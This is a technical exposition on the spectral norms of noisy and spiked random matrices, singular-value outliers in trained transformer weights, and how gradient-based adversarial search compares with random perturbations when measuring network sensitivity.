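G is an n × n matrix whose entries are independent normal variables with variance 1/n, so its norm is about 2. The directions u and v are chosen independently of G. The matrix uvᵀ sends v to u and every vector perpendicular to v to zero, and θ is the strength of this pattern.

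For θ = 3, the triangle inequality only places the norm between 1 and 5. For large n, the exact answer is

- ‖W‖ ≈ 2 if θ ≤ 1
- ‖W‖ ≈ θ + 1/θ if θ > 1.

The norm is therefore 3.33 for θ = 3, while a planted direction of strength 0.9 leaves no trace in the norm.

To derive this, let s be a singular value of W above 2, with input direction b and output direction a. Then Wb = sa and Wᵀa = sb, or

sa − Gb = θ(v·b)u and sb − Gᵀa = θ(u·a)v.

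Solve these equations for a and b, and take inner products with u and v. The terms that pair u with Gv nearly vanish, because G is independent of both directions. What remains is

u·a = θ g(s) (v·b) and v·b = θ g(s) (u·a),

where g(s) is the average of s/(s² − t²) over the singular values t of G. Multiplying the two equations gives θg(s) = 1. For the quarter-ellipse distribution of singular values, g(s) = (s − √(s² − 4))/2, which satisfies g + 1/g = s. Setting g = 1/θ gives s = θ + 1/θ. Since g falls from 1 at s = 2 towards 0 as s grows, a solution above 2 exists only if θ > 1.

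Above the threshold, an adversary who computes the worst direction of W also approximately finds the planted one. The cosine of the angle between them is about √(1 − 1/θ²), or 0.94 for θ = 3. Below the threshold, the two directions are almost perpendicular.

For a 1000 × 1000 matrix with entries of variance 1, the threshold is √1000 ≈ 31.6. Adding 0.03 to every entry is a rank-one change of norm 30, which is below the threshold, so the norm of the matrix does not change. Adding 0.1 to every entry is a rank-one change of norm 100, or 3.16 after dividing by √1000. The formula then gives a norm of 31.6 × (3.16 + 0.32) ≈ 110, the value in the earlier table of simulation faults.

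The threshold is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. For covariance matrices, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) states that a direction stands out once its variance exceeds σ²(1 + √c), where σ² is the noise variance and c is the ratio of columns to rows in the data.

A single very large weight also acts as a planted direction, with u and v pointing along one row and one column. In a 1000 × 1000 matrix, it must exceed about 31.6 standard deviations to raise the norm. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses this to diagnose trained layers with the shuffling test from the section on failure probabilities. Any singular value still above the noise edge after shuffling must come from large individual weights. In the paper's experiments, such singular values appeared just when a network that had learned to generalise lost test accuracy late in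 training.

### Singular values of trained networks

Trained weight matrices contain many learned directions. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention weights of 11 pretrained transformers with the Marchenko–Pastur law and treats singular values above the estimated edge of the noise as outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix were outliers, and these accounted for 88 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values.

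For a square matrix, the method puts the edge at twice the median squared singular value, which is too low even for pure noise. In a square Gaussian matrix, 31 per cent of the squared singular values exceed this edge, and they make up 72 per cent of the sum of squares. In LLaMA-2-7B, 37 per cent exceed it, which is only slightly more, so the share of the sum of squares is better evidence of learned structure than the count.

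Dewage and colleagues also deleted singular values and measured the effect on accuracy. Setting all outliers in Mistral-7B to zero lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, from 81 to 26 per cent, where guessing gives 25. In LLaMA-2-7B, deleting as many singular values below the edge as there were outliers above it lowered accuracy only from 76 to 71 per cent. The comparison favours the outliers, because the two tests used different models and the outliers make up most of each matrix.

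Singular values below the edge also contain learned information. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting 7,013 of them from the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, cut the MMLU score from 66 to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

The model of noise plus a few outliers fits early training better than late training. According to *Diffract* (2026), outliers first emerge from the bulk, and well-trained networks then develop heavy tails, in which the density of the squared singular values λ falls like λ^(−α) with α between 1.5 and 5. Such a tail has no upper edge. With α = 3, the largest of 1000 values of λ from the tail is typically about 32 times the value where the tail begins, so the spectral norm is more than five times the singular value at that point. A Gaussian formula with a fitted variance would miss most of this excess.

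### Measuring the worst case

The standard way to measure the norm of a single matrix A is power iteration, the repeated multiplication by A and its transpose described in the first section. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of the current vector x along vᵢ by sᵢ². After k rounds, the component along v₂ has shrunk by a factor of (s₂/s₁)^(2k) relative to the component along v₁. The estimate of the norm is ‖Ax‖, which is never too high because A stretches the unit vector x by that factor.

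The speed of convergence depends on the gap between the top two singular values. In the planted model with θ = 3, they are 3.33 and 2, so each round multiplies the unwanted components of x by at most 0.36 relative to the component along v₁. With n = 1000, ten rounds bring x to within about 0.001 of v₁. A Gaussian matrix has no such gap, so after ten rounds the estimate for a 1000 × 1000 matrix is about 61 instead of 63, and the direction takes far longer to converge.

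In a network, the response to a perturbation depends on the input, so power iteration on single layers is not enough. Attackers instead use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Farnia and colleagues describe two common attacks of this kind. The fast gradient method takes one step of length ε along the gradient. The projected gradient method takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the perturbation back into the ball of radius ε if it has left.

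A gradient search gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better starting point or more steps might find a perturbation that causes a larger change. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, as Dirksen and colleagues note, so for large networks we have to rely on upper and lower bounds. The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound that takes little compute. LipSDP, a method by Mahyar Fazlyab and co-authors, computes an upper bound in polynomial time by semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, but it takes a lot of compute for large networks.

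### Random testing against search

Random perturbations give a far weaker lower bound on the worst case than a gradient search does. For the single Gaussian row, the largest output among a million random directions is about 5.3, while the worst direction gives 31.6. The largest output among N random directions grows like √(2 ln N), so doubling it from 5.3 would take 10²⁴ directions.

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) applies the same formula to the weights of a network. Near a trained model, let a be the gradient of its score, so that a small weight change δ improves the score by about a·δ. The best of N Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation σ gains σ‖a‖√(2 ln N) on average, regardless of the number of weights D. A step of the same length along a gains σ‖a‖√D. With half a billion weights and 1000 perturbations, the best perturbation gains about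 3.7σ‖a‖, while the gradient step would gain about 22,000σ‖a‖ if the score stayed linear that far.

Random search can still be useful because its gain does not shrink as the network grows. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko combined the best random perturbations and raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions by roughly 10 percentage points. Combining perturbations worked only at a scale of about σ = 10⁻⁴, where the score is close to linear.

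In a small transformer that had forgotten one of its tasks, they also compared random perturbations in all directions with random perturbations of the same length inside the subspace spanned by roughly the first ten gradient steps of retraining. They kept the best perturbation from each search.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and optimised weight changes of equal length in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Along random directions, scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. Along the direction found by gradient search, all four scores collapsed at the smallest distance tested.

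Chen and colleagues also derived a guarantee for the average score under Gaussian noise. If this average is 0.9 for noise of standard deviation σ, it stays above 0.5 after any weight change of length up to 1.28σ. For Qwen2.5-7B with σ = 0.003, that length is 0.0038, while the noise has a length of about 250. The model therefore tolerates random changes more than 60,000 times longer than the largest deliberate change the guarantee covers.

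*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested input perturbations by changing tokens (words or pieces of words) at random positions in 300 text passages and measuring how badly six small language models then predicted the text. At each position, the attack used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements and kept the most damaging one. The control put random tokens in the same positions. The attack worsened predictions more than the control did in all six models.

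*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on 72 cases in which a change to the input had made a language model fail. The experiment moved the activations at one layer, which are the values the network computes there, halfway back towards their values for the original input. For comparison, it also added random vectors of the same length as this correction.

| Quantity perturbed | Outcome | Random | Chosen with the gradient or the known difference |
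|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of GPT-2's input tokens (Chan and colleagues) | Prediction loss, 3.92 for unchanged text | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| 30% of GPT-2's input tokens | Prediction loss | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| Weights of a small transformer (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko) | Answers exactly right after the best perturbation | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Activations at one layer (*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*) | Failures repaired | 2.8% | 51.4% |

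The gap is smallest for tokens, partly because replacing a token at random is already a large change. The attack was also weak, since it could not choose the positions, and lengthening the shortlist from 50 to 100 raised the loss at 30 per cent to 11.65. The activation experiment has the opposite bias because its direction came from the correct run of the same example, which would not be available when correcting a real failure.

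Networks often have many sensitive directions instead of one. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 test images and searched for the nearest point to each at which an image classifier's predicted class changes. They then repeated the search in directions perpendicular to all those already found. After 50 directions, the perturbations for a normally trained network were still hard to see. The boundary also curved much more within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random ones, so random probes would underestimate both the network's sensitivity and the boundary's curvature.

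*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how sharply the loss curves when a vector is added to one layer's activations in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used Lanczos iteration, which is related to power iteration but converges faster. In all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest one found. The true ratios are probably higher, because 40 iterations in a space of about 4,000 dimensions find the largest curvatures much more reliably than the smallest.
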